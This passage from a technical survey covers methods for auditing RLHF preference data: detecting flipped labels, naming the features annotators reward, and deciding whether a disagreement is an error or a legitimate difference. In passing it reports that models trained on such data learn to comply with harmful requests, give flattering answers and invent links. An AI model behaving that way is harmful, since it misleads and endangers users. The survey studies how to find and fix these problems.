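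Min and colleagues also tested something close to a conflict between conventions. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a less skilled annotator, Bob, who both judged HelpSteer2 responses by adding up weighted ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice penalized verbosity, while all five versions of Bob rewarded it. Bob initially agreed with Alice on about 73% of pairs. The researchers calculated how each of Bob's 8,218 labels affected a model's loss on 432 pairs labeled by Alice. They then trained a classifier to separate the harmful labels from the helpful ones by their ratings, and used it to adjust Bob's weights. This raised agreement by 15.8%, whereas two methods based on the distance between examples lowered it.

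This suggests that a few hundred trusted labels can reveal which qualities a source weighs differently from the target. The simulation was simpler than a real audit, though, because Alice and Bob agreed on all four ratings of every response and differed only in how they combined them.

### RE-PO

Some methods estimate which labels are wrong while training the chatbot. RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, uses the same probability formula as Crowd-BT but replaces the item scores with the language model's own preferences. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p and the annotator's reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

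w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

The model then trains on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w. η becomes the average of w over the annotator's labels. For example, if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 5%, w is 0.32 for an annotator with reliability 0.9 and 0.07 for one with reliability 0.6.

In the 60/40 pool, these weights barely distinguish between the conflicting labels. If p is 0.58 for the thorough answer and every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9, a label for the thorough answer gets a weight of 0.93 and one for the terse answer gets 0.87. Without annotator IDs, RE-PO treats the whole dataset as the work of one annotator, as Cao and colleagues did in their UltraFeedback experiments. They justify this by noting that two annotators are equivalent to one with their average reliability. This averaging is a problem for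 an audit because annotators with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, in a 60/40 ratio, become a single annotator with a reliability of 0.58.

The researchers checked the reliability estimates by adding random errors to copies of UltraFeedback, and the estimates closely followed the true error rates. They didn't test systematic flips this way. Their proof that the estimates converge to the true values assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

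They also ran RE-PO on the real labels of MultiPref's 227 annotators. Most had an estimated reliability close to 1, with a tail of lower values. These estimates are much higher than those from Huang and colleagues' Dawid-Skene model, partly because that model counted ties as a third answer. RE-PO's estimates also start high, between 0.80 and 0.99, and when the model gives both answers equal probability, w equals the current η. An annotator who labels mostly close calls can therefore keep a high estimate with little evidence to support it.

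Some of the labels that RE-PO weights lowest do seem to be wrong. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for a single number that gives the topic of a text. Both responses start with the right number, but the preferred one goes on to invent and answer a series of other questions. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

### How much a single label can reveal

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) also uses Crowd-BT's formula, but gives a reliability w to each comparison instead of each annotator. With a separate weight for each label, the method could explain any dataset by reversing every label the model contradicts, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1, or full trust, unless the model strongly contradicts the label.

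Luo and colleagues also prove a limit for all methods of this kind. Suppose we know the true difference d between two responses' scores, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. With only one label, even the best possible test misjudges whether it is flipped with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lower-scored response is preferred 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1, 12% when they differ by 2 and 1.8% when they differ by 4. Recovering every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires score differences that grow in proportion to the logarithm of n. For 100,000 pairs, ln(n) is 11.5, and with a difference of that size the higher-scored response is preferred more than 99.99% of the time. Real datasets contain many closer pairs, so no method can find all their flipped labels from one label per pair.

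The limit matters less for detecting a convention, because the auditor can combine many pairs. Among 200 pairs with a score difference of 1, we expect a source that follows the target to choose the better response in about 146, and a source that reverses the target to choose it in about 54. The standard deviation of each count is only 6.3, so the two cases are easy to tell apart even though no single label is conclusive.

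RW-DPO itself doesn't combine pairs this way, and systematic flips can mislead it. It starts from an ordinary DPO fit and corrects the labels that disagree with it. Luo and colleagues point out that if flips depend on the content of the responses, even a minority of them can pull the starting fit in the wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays near that fit. In simulations, they compared random flips with flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The table shows errors in the estimated preference weights, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

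| Method | Relative error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips | Error in direction, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 0.566 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.153 |

RW-DPO closed 53% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on correct labels when the flips were random, but only 28% when they depended on a feature. It barely improved the direction of the weights, which determines how the model ranks responses. It still did slightly better than the other robust methods in the comparison.

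The researchers tested an actual language model only with randomly flipped labels. They flipped 10–30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, and RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others. Between a quarter and a half of its flags were correct, compared with 91% in a simulation where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels.

### Contradictions between similar prompts

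Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. Their method is named after the Shapley value, which measures a player's contribution to a game by averaging over every possible team. For each pair of responses, they find the 15 other pairs in the dataset with the most similar prompts. They measure how likely a language model is to pick the response recorded as preferred, first without an example and then after seeing one of the neighboring pairs with its label. The pair's score is the average change across the 15 neighbors, adjusted for what is normal in that neighborhood.

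They flag extreme scores in both directions. A very negative score means the recorded choice became much less likely after the model was given annotators' labels for similar prompts. A very positive score usually means the choice was implausible before the model was given these examples, and they made it somewhat more plausible. A stronger language model then compares each flagged pair with its most contradictory neighbor and judges whether either label is wrong.

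Song and colleagues used the existing labels of HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 without flipping any. They flagged 8,500 of 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, and the judge confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the comparisons. It attributed the contradiction to the flagged pair itself in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen pairs. On HelpSteer2, it confirmed 18 of 70 suspected contradictions and 4 of 70 in a control group. In one HH-RLHF example, a user who has been drinking asks about driving, and the preferred response suggests a test drive. In the neighboring pair, the preferred response refuses to help someone cheat their way out of a drunk-driving charge.

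The researchers report that filters based on the model's unaided probability miss over 99% of the faulty pairs with negative scores. This is partly by construction, since these pairs tend to look ordinary until the model is given their neighbors. Across all the pairs, the loss of a partly trained DPO model ranked confirmed contradictions somewhat better than the neighbor score did (AUC 0.706 versus 0.657), using a similar amount of compute. The neighbor score, however, is available before training and comes with a contrasting example for a reviewer to read.

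A contrasting example is especially useful for finding conventions, but the judge's instructions assume a single standard. The judge must confirm a contradiction only if a label is objectively wrong, and its instructions give "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of a guideline. In some confirmed cases, raters preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal, which may have been the correct choice for a worker in HH-RLHF's helpfulness task. The 3,873 pairs counted as flawed in Song and colleagues' audit could therefore include many labels that correctly follow a different convention. Judges also disagree with each other. When three language models from different companies reviewed contradictions in the test data, all three agreed on only 48% of the comparisons.

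The search can also miss a conflict if one vendor supplied all the pairs on a topic, because the neighbors will then share its convention. Where sources cover the same topics and the pairs are tagged by source, the auditor can check whether contradictions tend to occur between sources. Suppose the two neighbors came from different sources in half of the cases the judge reviewed, but in 160 of the 200 confirmed contradictions. If source made no difference, we would expect about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. Isolated labeling mistakes would rarely produce such an excess unless one source made far more of them than the other. The auditor should therefore also check whether the contradictions concern the same kind of response.

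## Describing in words what each subset rewards

To decide whether a source's labeling convention conflicts with the target standard, a developer needs a description of what its annotators wanted, such as "annotators reject refusals". A low agreement rate or a list of contradictory pairs doesn't provide one. An auditor could write such descriptions after reading a few hundred pairs, but long responses differ in many ways, and readers easily overlook differences they don't expect. Several recent methods find the differences automatically and use a language model to describe them.

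### From response differences to named features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, first look for ways in which responses differ and bring in the labels only at the end:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract response B's embedding from response A's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few features. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, with about four active on an average pair. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
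3. Give a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. Repeat this with other samples to get five candidate descriptions.
4. Have a second language model read 300 other pairs and judge which response fits each description better. Keep the description whose judgments correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if the correlation could be due to chance.
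5. Fit a logistic regression of the labels on each remaining feature:

P(A is preferred) = σ(α + β × feature value + γ × difference in word count)

The last term controls for length.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in response A's predicted win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where response B does. Since they randomized the order of the responses, if responses with more of the feature win a share w of comparisons, the difference is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. An effect of −31 points therefore means these responses win about 35% of the time, not 19% (50 − 31).

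### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first four steps don't use the labels. They identify the features on which a dataset's paired responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. Expressed preferences are the measurable preferences that also predict which response the annotators chose.

A source's labels can't reveal a convention about a feature that never varies among its responses. If a vendor's annotators only compared polite answers with each other, their labels contain no information about rudeness. PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features that vary depend on how the responses were generated. Annotators for both datasets had the same instruction to start conversations about values. The responses from PRISM's 21 models differ in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for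 four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice.

An auditor should therefore check how often a feature varies before reporting that two sources agree on it. If a feature varies in only 1% of a source's 10,000 pairs, only 100 labels are informative about it. The same problem arises if the auditor starts from the target guideline instead of the data. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria. Many described behavior that rarely or never came up in their experiments, so they worked with 89.

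### What the datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments from SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for the Tülu 3 chatbot. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math questions, so their results don't cover labeling conflicts on such prompts. The table shows some of the features they found. The win rates in the last column follow from the reported effects.

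| Dataset | Feature of the response | Share of pairs | Effect, in points | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 | 35% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 | 60% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | 9% | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | 9% | −14 | 43% |
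| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | 13% | −34 | 33% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | 18% | +10 | 55% |

Each dataset has its own features, so these rows are hard to compare directly. The researchers therefore chose 12 general descriptions and had a language model apply them to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Preferences in Reddit and LMArena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favored an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Reddit users favored critical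 answers that stress negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators rejected them.

Some of these reversals may come from differences in the prompts. People applying a single standard could enjoy a joke under a lighthearted Reddit post and dislike one in a conversation about abortion. The conflict over refusals is harder to explain this way. In HH-RLHF, the response that refuses a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of the time, and even that modest figure may average helpfulness labels, which favor compliance, with harmlessness labels, which favor refusal. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, voters almost always chose the response that writes sexual or otherwise toxic content over the one that declines. A developer who pools the two datasets combines opposite conventions about such requests.

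The named features account for much, but not all, of what makes the labels predictable. Across five datasets, Movva and colleagues found that the features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model and 0.5 for guessing. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. An auditor who finds no conflict among HH-RLHF's named features has therefore missed most of what its annotators responded to.

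The researchers also compared the features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. Using a language model as the judge, they matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features. They also matched 33.3% to at least one of four random inactive features, so the judge was probably lenient, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

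### Flipping the refusal labels

Movva and colleagues then tested whether they could use the refusal feature to repair LMArena's labels. They ranked the pairs by the feature's strength, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, and trained a reward model on the result. They tested the model on RewardBench 2, where it picks the correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

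Without flips, the reward model chose correctly on only 8.9% of the safety questions, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. With 1,000 flips, its accuracy on these questions rose to 46.2% and didn't change significantly on the other parts of the benchmark, including math and instruction-following. The flipped pairs are less than half a percent of the roughly 240,000 votes in the two LMArena releases that the researchers started from.

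The gain is good evidence that the description identified the right pairs, but it doesn't show that the model learned when to refuse. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for superficial shortcuts, found that apologetic refusals in RewardBench 2's safety part reliably mark the correct answer. A reward model that only learned to score apologies highly would also improve. To rule this out, an auditor could add harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and check that the model still scores the helpful answer higher.

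Flipping the same 1,000 labels also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. The Elo scores of 16 out of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Whether flipping such pairs is better than deleting them depends on how certain the auditor is about the target label.

### Features that divide annotators

A source's average effect doesn't show whether its annotators agree with each other. Where the data include annotator IDs, Movva and colleagues give each annotator a separate slope for the feature:

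P(annotator a prefers A) = σ(α + β_a × feature value + γ × difference in word count)

A random-slopes model treats the slopes β_a as normally distributed and estimates the mean and standard deviation of that distribution. A large standard deviation means that annotators disagree about the feature. The model measures something close to persistent disagreement, but for one feature across many pairs instead of for one pair.

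The table shows some of the estimates for Community Alignment. The last column gives the share of annotators whose slope would have the opposite sign from the mean slope if slopes were normally distributed.

| Feature of the response | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Opposite sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
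| Emphasizes sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Gives direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasizes outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Nearly all annotators prefer direct suggestions, so a developer can treat that as the source's shared convention. Most also prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer prose, so that preference is not a shared convention. Annotators' slopes for outdoor activities have opposite signs, but this matters much less because all the slopes are close to zero. Even an annotator two standard deviations above the mean has a slope of only 0.12, which raises the odds of choosing a response by 13% for each standard deviation of the feature.

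The researchers also tested whether a feature's slope differed between demographic groups. The preference for lists varied with age, education and gender. An auditor can run the same regression with source tags in place of demographic groups to find which features two vendors reward differently.

### Asking a model to propose principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) uses a language model to read one labeled pair at a time and propose principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. After similar principles are merged, the model applies each one to every pair, either voting for a response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few as a "constitution". If the constitution describes the labels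 well, a model that follows it should reproduce them on new pairs.

This works even for a convention that the model would normally reject. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the human labels in a sample from AlpacaEval and derived constitutions from 65 of the pairs. On other pairs, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one.

The principles can also be compared across datasets. The researchers tested "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" on PRISM and LMArena. Where it was relevant, it predicted 58.0% of PRISM's labels but only 40.8% of LMArena's. With about 520 LMArena pairs, 40.8% is about four standard deviations below 50%, so the reversal is very unlikely to be chance. In HH-RLHF, the researchers derived separate constitutions from 100 helpfulness labels and 100 harmlessness labels. The harmlessness constitutions all included principles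 against promoting illegal acts, while the helpfulness ones often favored an engaging tone. Neither kind transferred well to the other's data.

Another of their comparisons shows how selecting pairs by the chosen response can mislead. They studied two groups of PRISM annotators from different regions, one that liked Mistral 7B more than average and one that disliked Llama 2 7B. The first group's constitutions favored concise answers, and the second's often asked for more detail. But the researchers used only 30 pairs for the first group, and in all of them annotators had chosen Mistral's answer over another model's. Any typical trait of Mistral's answers would predict those labels, whether or not the annotators cared about it. An auditor comparing two groups' conventions should also include pairs where a group's favorite model lost.

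Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Its principles tended to be general, such as answering directly, and missed LMArena's preference for unsafe responses. The 10% cutoff may be one reason they missed it, since explicit refusals appear in only 8.8% of LMArena's pairs. However, Inverse Constitutional AI did as well or better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and each method found significant features that the other missed.

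A single pair can be explained in many ways, so *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) groups pairs by their embedding differences and has the model propose principles from several similar pairs at once. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides open-source software that measures which personality traits a preference dataset encourages, and reports results for MultiPref, PRISM and LMArena.

### Tying each effect to a kind of prompt

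Suppose a source's annotators choose refusals 90% of the time on dangerous requests and 10% on harmless ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, refusals win half of all comparisons, and a regression over the whole source shows no effect. Movva and colleagues left prompts out of the embeddings because including them didn't improve predictions. But they checked this with a linear model, which can't easily represent a preference that reverses from one kind of prompt to another.

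Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, address this by describing prompts and responses separately. They run a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of a language model as it reads each pair. They then group prompt features that tend to occur together, which gives kinds of prompt, and group response features whose differences between chosen and rejected responses rise and fall together. For each combination, they calculate

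effect = (average chosen-minus-rejected difference on this kind of prompt) − (the same average on all other prompts)

The subtraction removes preferences that hold throughout the dataset, such as a general taste for longer answers. But a positive effect then doesn't show that annotators favored the feature. If refusals have an average difference of −0.4 on most prompts and −0.1 on medical ones, the effect for medical prompts is +0.3, even though annotators tended to reject refusals there. An auditor should therefore report the average for the prompt group alongside the effect.

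A second version of the method groups pairs by what the two responses contain, ignoring which one the annotator chose. It then looks for groups where the chosen responses have more of a feature than they do in other groups, and keeps only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

Bhalla and colleagues checked their predictions by training a model, whereas the other two methods were checked this way only for the refusal labels. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on Dolci, the open preference data for the Olmo 3 models, and measured how the model's answers changed. The response-based version's predictions explained 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-based version's explained 58%. The second figure is lower partly because many of the prompt groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data.

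The response-based version found Dolci pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model complied with harmful requests more often than before. The prompt-based version found narrower problems, including flattering answers to physics questions, fan fiction on taboo themes, and links, mostly invented by the model, in answers on sensitive topics. These problems would be easy to miss in a dataset-wide average, and they were hard to fix. The best interventions reduced every prompt-specific behavior they targeted, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

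### Testing the description

A feature that predicts choices may not be the reason for them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Brown comes first in the alphabet, and people know that this is almost certainly irrelevant, but a standard preference model lacks that knowledge. The sustainability effect in Community Alignment raises the same problem. People who asked for formal outfits or help with building a website got advice about renting clothes and green web hosting, which suggests that the convention is closer to "reject irrelevant advice". Dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Most target standards would also reject irrelevant advice, but a reward model could still learn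 to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

An auditor can ask the annotators for the reason. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movie choices, with about 450 people each, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants the preferences a model had inferred from their choices and let them correct the list. The corrections further improved predictions of later choices. If the annotators are no longer available, the auditor can edit responses so that only the named feature changes and have new annotators judge them under the vendor's guideline. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such edited pairs to test explanations of reward models. Its tests show what a model learned but not what the annotators intended.

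A description can also be too narrow or too broad. LMArena's refusal feature is active on 16% of pairs, almost twice the share in which a language model found an explicit refusal. The other pairs may contain partial refusals, warnings or something else. To find out, an auditor has to read pairs with weak as well as strong feature values. Movva and colleagues recommend this check for all their descriptions.

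The language models that propose and apply the descriptions add their own interpretations. Given the same constitutions, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels and GPT-3.5 matched only 39%. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) kept the principles fixed and changed how they were applied. A judge that weighed all the principles together agreed with a majority vote of the separate principles on only 73% of pairs. Votes from different language models also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from the same model. Two sources can therefore seem to differ because different models described them, so an auditor should use the same model and instructions for both, then repeat the comparison with another company's model.

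People should be able to apply the description too. The auditor can give a few readers the description and 100 new pairs from the source, then ask them to predict the hidden labels. If the description is "this source rejects refusals", each pair would contain one refusal. At LMArena's average rate, readers who followed the description would predict about 65 of the 100 labels correctly, three standard deviations above chance. Anchor labels on the same pairs would show how often the described convention and the target disagree.

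## Deciding whether a disagreement is an error or a legitimate difference

Suppose an audit shows that one vendor's annotators prefer answers with warnings, while the developer's target standard favors short answers. This conflict alone doesn't make the vendor's labels wrong, because the annotators may have followed their instructions perfectly or given an honest opinion that the developer has reason to respect. How to handle the labels depends largely on what they are for. Researchers have debated this problem mostly for older labeling tasks, such as hate speech detection.

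### Disagreement as information

Most labeled datasets keep one label per item, usually the majority's. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* for taking differences between annotators seriously, an approach they call data perspectivism. In its weak form, developers collect several judgments of each item but still combine them into one label. In its strong form, they keep every judgment for training and testing. The paper suggests at least 12 annotators for a two-way choice, so that a real majority can be distinguished from chance. If 12 people guess at random, a split of 10 to 2 or wider occurs 4% of the time. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and four people guessing at random would all agree one time in eight.

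In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the term "human label variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right. Plank counts lapses of attention and similar mistakes as errors, not variation. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Plank cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data, even though the task sounds objective. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which even experts grading ovarian cancer slides had an agreement of only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

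Low agreement doesn't make every view legitimate. If a grading system gives each tumor one correct grade, pathologists who choose different grades can't all be right, and their disagreement is evidence that the slide is hard to read. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) separates subjectivity, where a judgment depends on personal perspective, from reliability, which is how consistently a person judges, whatever their view.

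Perspectivists also point to better predictions, but these don't settle whether a disagreement is an error, because models can learn consistent errors too. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), models that account for individual annotators have matched or beaten models trained on combined labels in hate speech detection and emotion classification. Plank is more cautious, noting that training directly on uncombined labels has so far worked better for images than for text. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that such gains often come from learning how individual annotators behave, not from patterns that demographic groups share. Individual behavior reflects values, but also habits such as favoring the response on the left. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn,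 from random variation, which it can't. Systematic variation can include errors, such as when an annotator misreads the guideline the same way every time.

Both Plank and Basile and colleagues list separating errors from legitimate variation as an open problem.

### One rule or many beliefs

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset creators should decide in advance which kind of disagreement they want. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own beliefs, as in a survey. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels.

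To show the difference, the researchers had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

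In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement between annotators, but a short definition removed none. Annotators who had only the definition seem to have fallen back on their own views, since they disagreed on much the same posts as those who gave personal opinions. Many preference datasets resemble the definition-only group. An instruction to choose the "more helpful" response sounds like a rule, but annotators still have to decide most of what "helpful" means. Röttger and colleagues call the result an undesirable middle ground, because such data neither reflect one belief consistently nor record a range of beliefs in an interpretable way.

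The vendor's instructions therefore matter as much to an auditor as its labels. If the vendor had detailed guidelines and some labels depart from them, either the annotators made mistakes or the guidelines have a gap. If the vendor asked annotators for their opinions, the auditor can say that the labels don't fit the target but not that they are wrong. High agreement within a source doesn't prove quality, because a vendor whose detailed guidelines contradict the target could reach a κ of 0.78 as easily as one whose guidelines match it.

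### Why annotators split on preference pairs

*Diverging Preferences* applies these ideas to chatbot data. The researchers looked at pairs where each response was preferred by at least one annotator, leaving out those with only ties and slight preferences. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples from both datasets and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

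| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
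| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator mistakes. The table supports this only indirectly, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. If two responses differ in length, a careless click produces the same split as a difference in taste. The researchers also only partly agreed on the causes. When three of them independently classified 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement beyond chance was just under 0.6. Still, Yeh and colleagues collected reasons from annotators and also found few simple mistakes among the HH-RLHF pairs on which people disagreed.

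The last row needs separate treatment because some annotators may have missed a factual error. Keeping their labels as a legitimate perspective would leave those mistakes in the dataset.

An auditor can't find pairs that divide annotators by looking for small gaps between a standard reward model's scores for the two responses. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 for divided pairs, and it rose to 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. When small gaps were used to detect divided pairs, Bradley-Terry models had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a spread of ratings for each response reached 0.58 to 0.65, which is still unreliable for a single pair.

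Language models used as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, one judge declared a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. If a developer relabels a pool with such a judge, most of the disagreements will disappear from the data without anyone having decided whether they were errors or legitimate differences.

### Asking annotators to review their own labels

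*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates errors from variation more directly. Four annotators labeled 500 natural language inference items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all the anonymized explanations, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accept their own explanation.

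In one item, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to decide whether it follows that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the two statements contradict each other. In the second round, that annotator correctly rejected their own explanation for this answer, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

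| Labels kept | Explanations | Different labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's α) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author still accepts the explanation | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those whose explanation most other annotators accept | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Annotators withdrew 11% of their explanations, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) turned out to be errors. Even after this cleaning, many items had more than one label that an annotator still defended, so the dataset contains both errors and real variation. The high agreement in the last row is partly automatic, because dropping labels that other annotators reject also drops minority views. Some people may also have withdrawn a label because another explanation persuaded them, rather than because they noticed a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that the two rounds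 make it possible to estimate how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ.

The researchers also tested whether software could find the errors without a second round. They had several methods rank the labels and counted the errors among the 100 most suspicious. A random ranking would find about 15. Ranking labels by the average probability a trained model gave them, a score similar to the one in confident learning, found 24. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, found 46, and ranking by the other annotators' judgments found 47, so even the best lists contained more valid labels than errors.

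An auditor could run the same procedure on a few hundred disputed preference pairs. Suppose a vendor's annotator chose the long answer about ibuprofen and paracetamol because it mentions kidney disease, and still accepts that reason a month later. The label is then not an error, but it may still conflict with the target standard. More review by the same annotators will not resolve that conflict, because the reasons for both answers can make sense.

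### What role the annotators have

Whether a sensible label should count depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for annotators.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the developers, who don't have time to judge every response. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favored annotators who agreed with them. In the evidence model, annotators supply information that the developers lack, either about facts or about what a community believes. Coyne puts HH-RLHF here because Anthropic let workers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. In the authority model, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public. In jury learning, for example,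 a developer chooses which groups' judgments should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportion.

The same conflict has a different meaning in each case. In the 60/40 pool, most labels favor thorough answers and a minority favor terse ones:

| Role of the annotators | Meaning of the 60/40 split | What makes a label wrong | How to resolve the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developers' judgment | At least one group misunderstood what the developers want | The developers would choose differently | Follow the anchor set |
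| Give evidence about a fact | At least one group is mistaken | The fact contradicts it | Consult experts or reliable sources |
| Give evidence about a community's views | About 60% of the community prefers thorough answers, if the sample is representative | It misreports the annotator's view | Correct the sample and keep the percentage |
| Hold authority as representatives | The thorough answer won a vote | The annotator had no right to vote, or clicked the wrong button | Apply a voting rule chosen beforehand |

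A majority is good evidence about a fact only if annotators' mistakes are independent. If 101 annotators are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Annotators who follow the same incorrect guideline all make the same mistake, so adding more of them barely helps.

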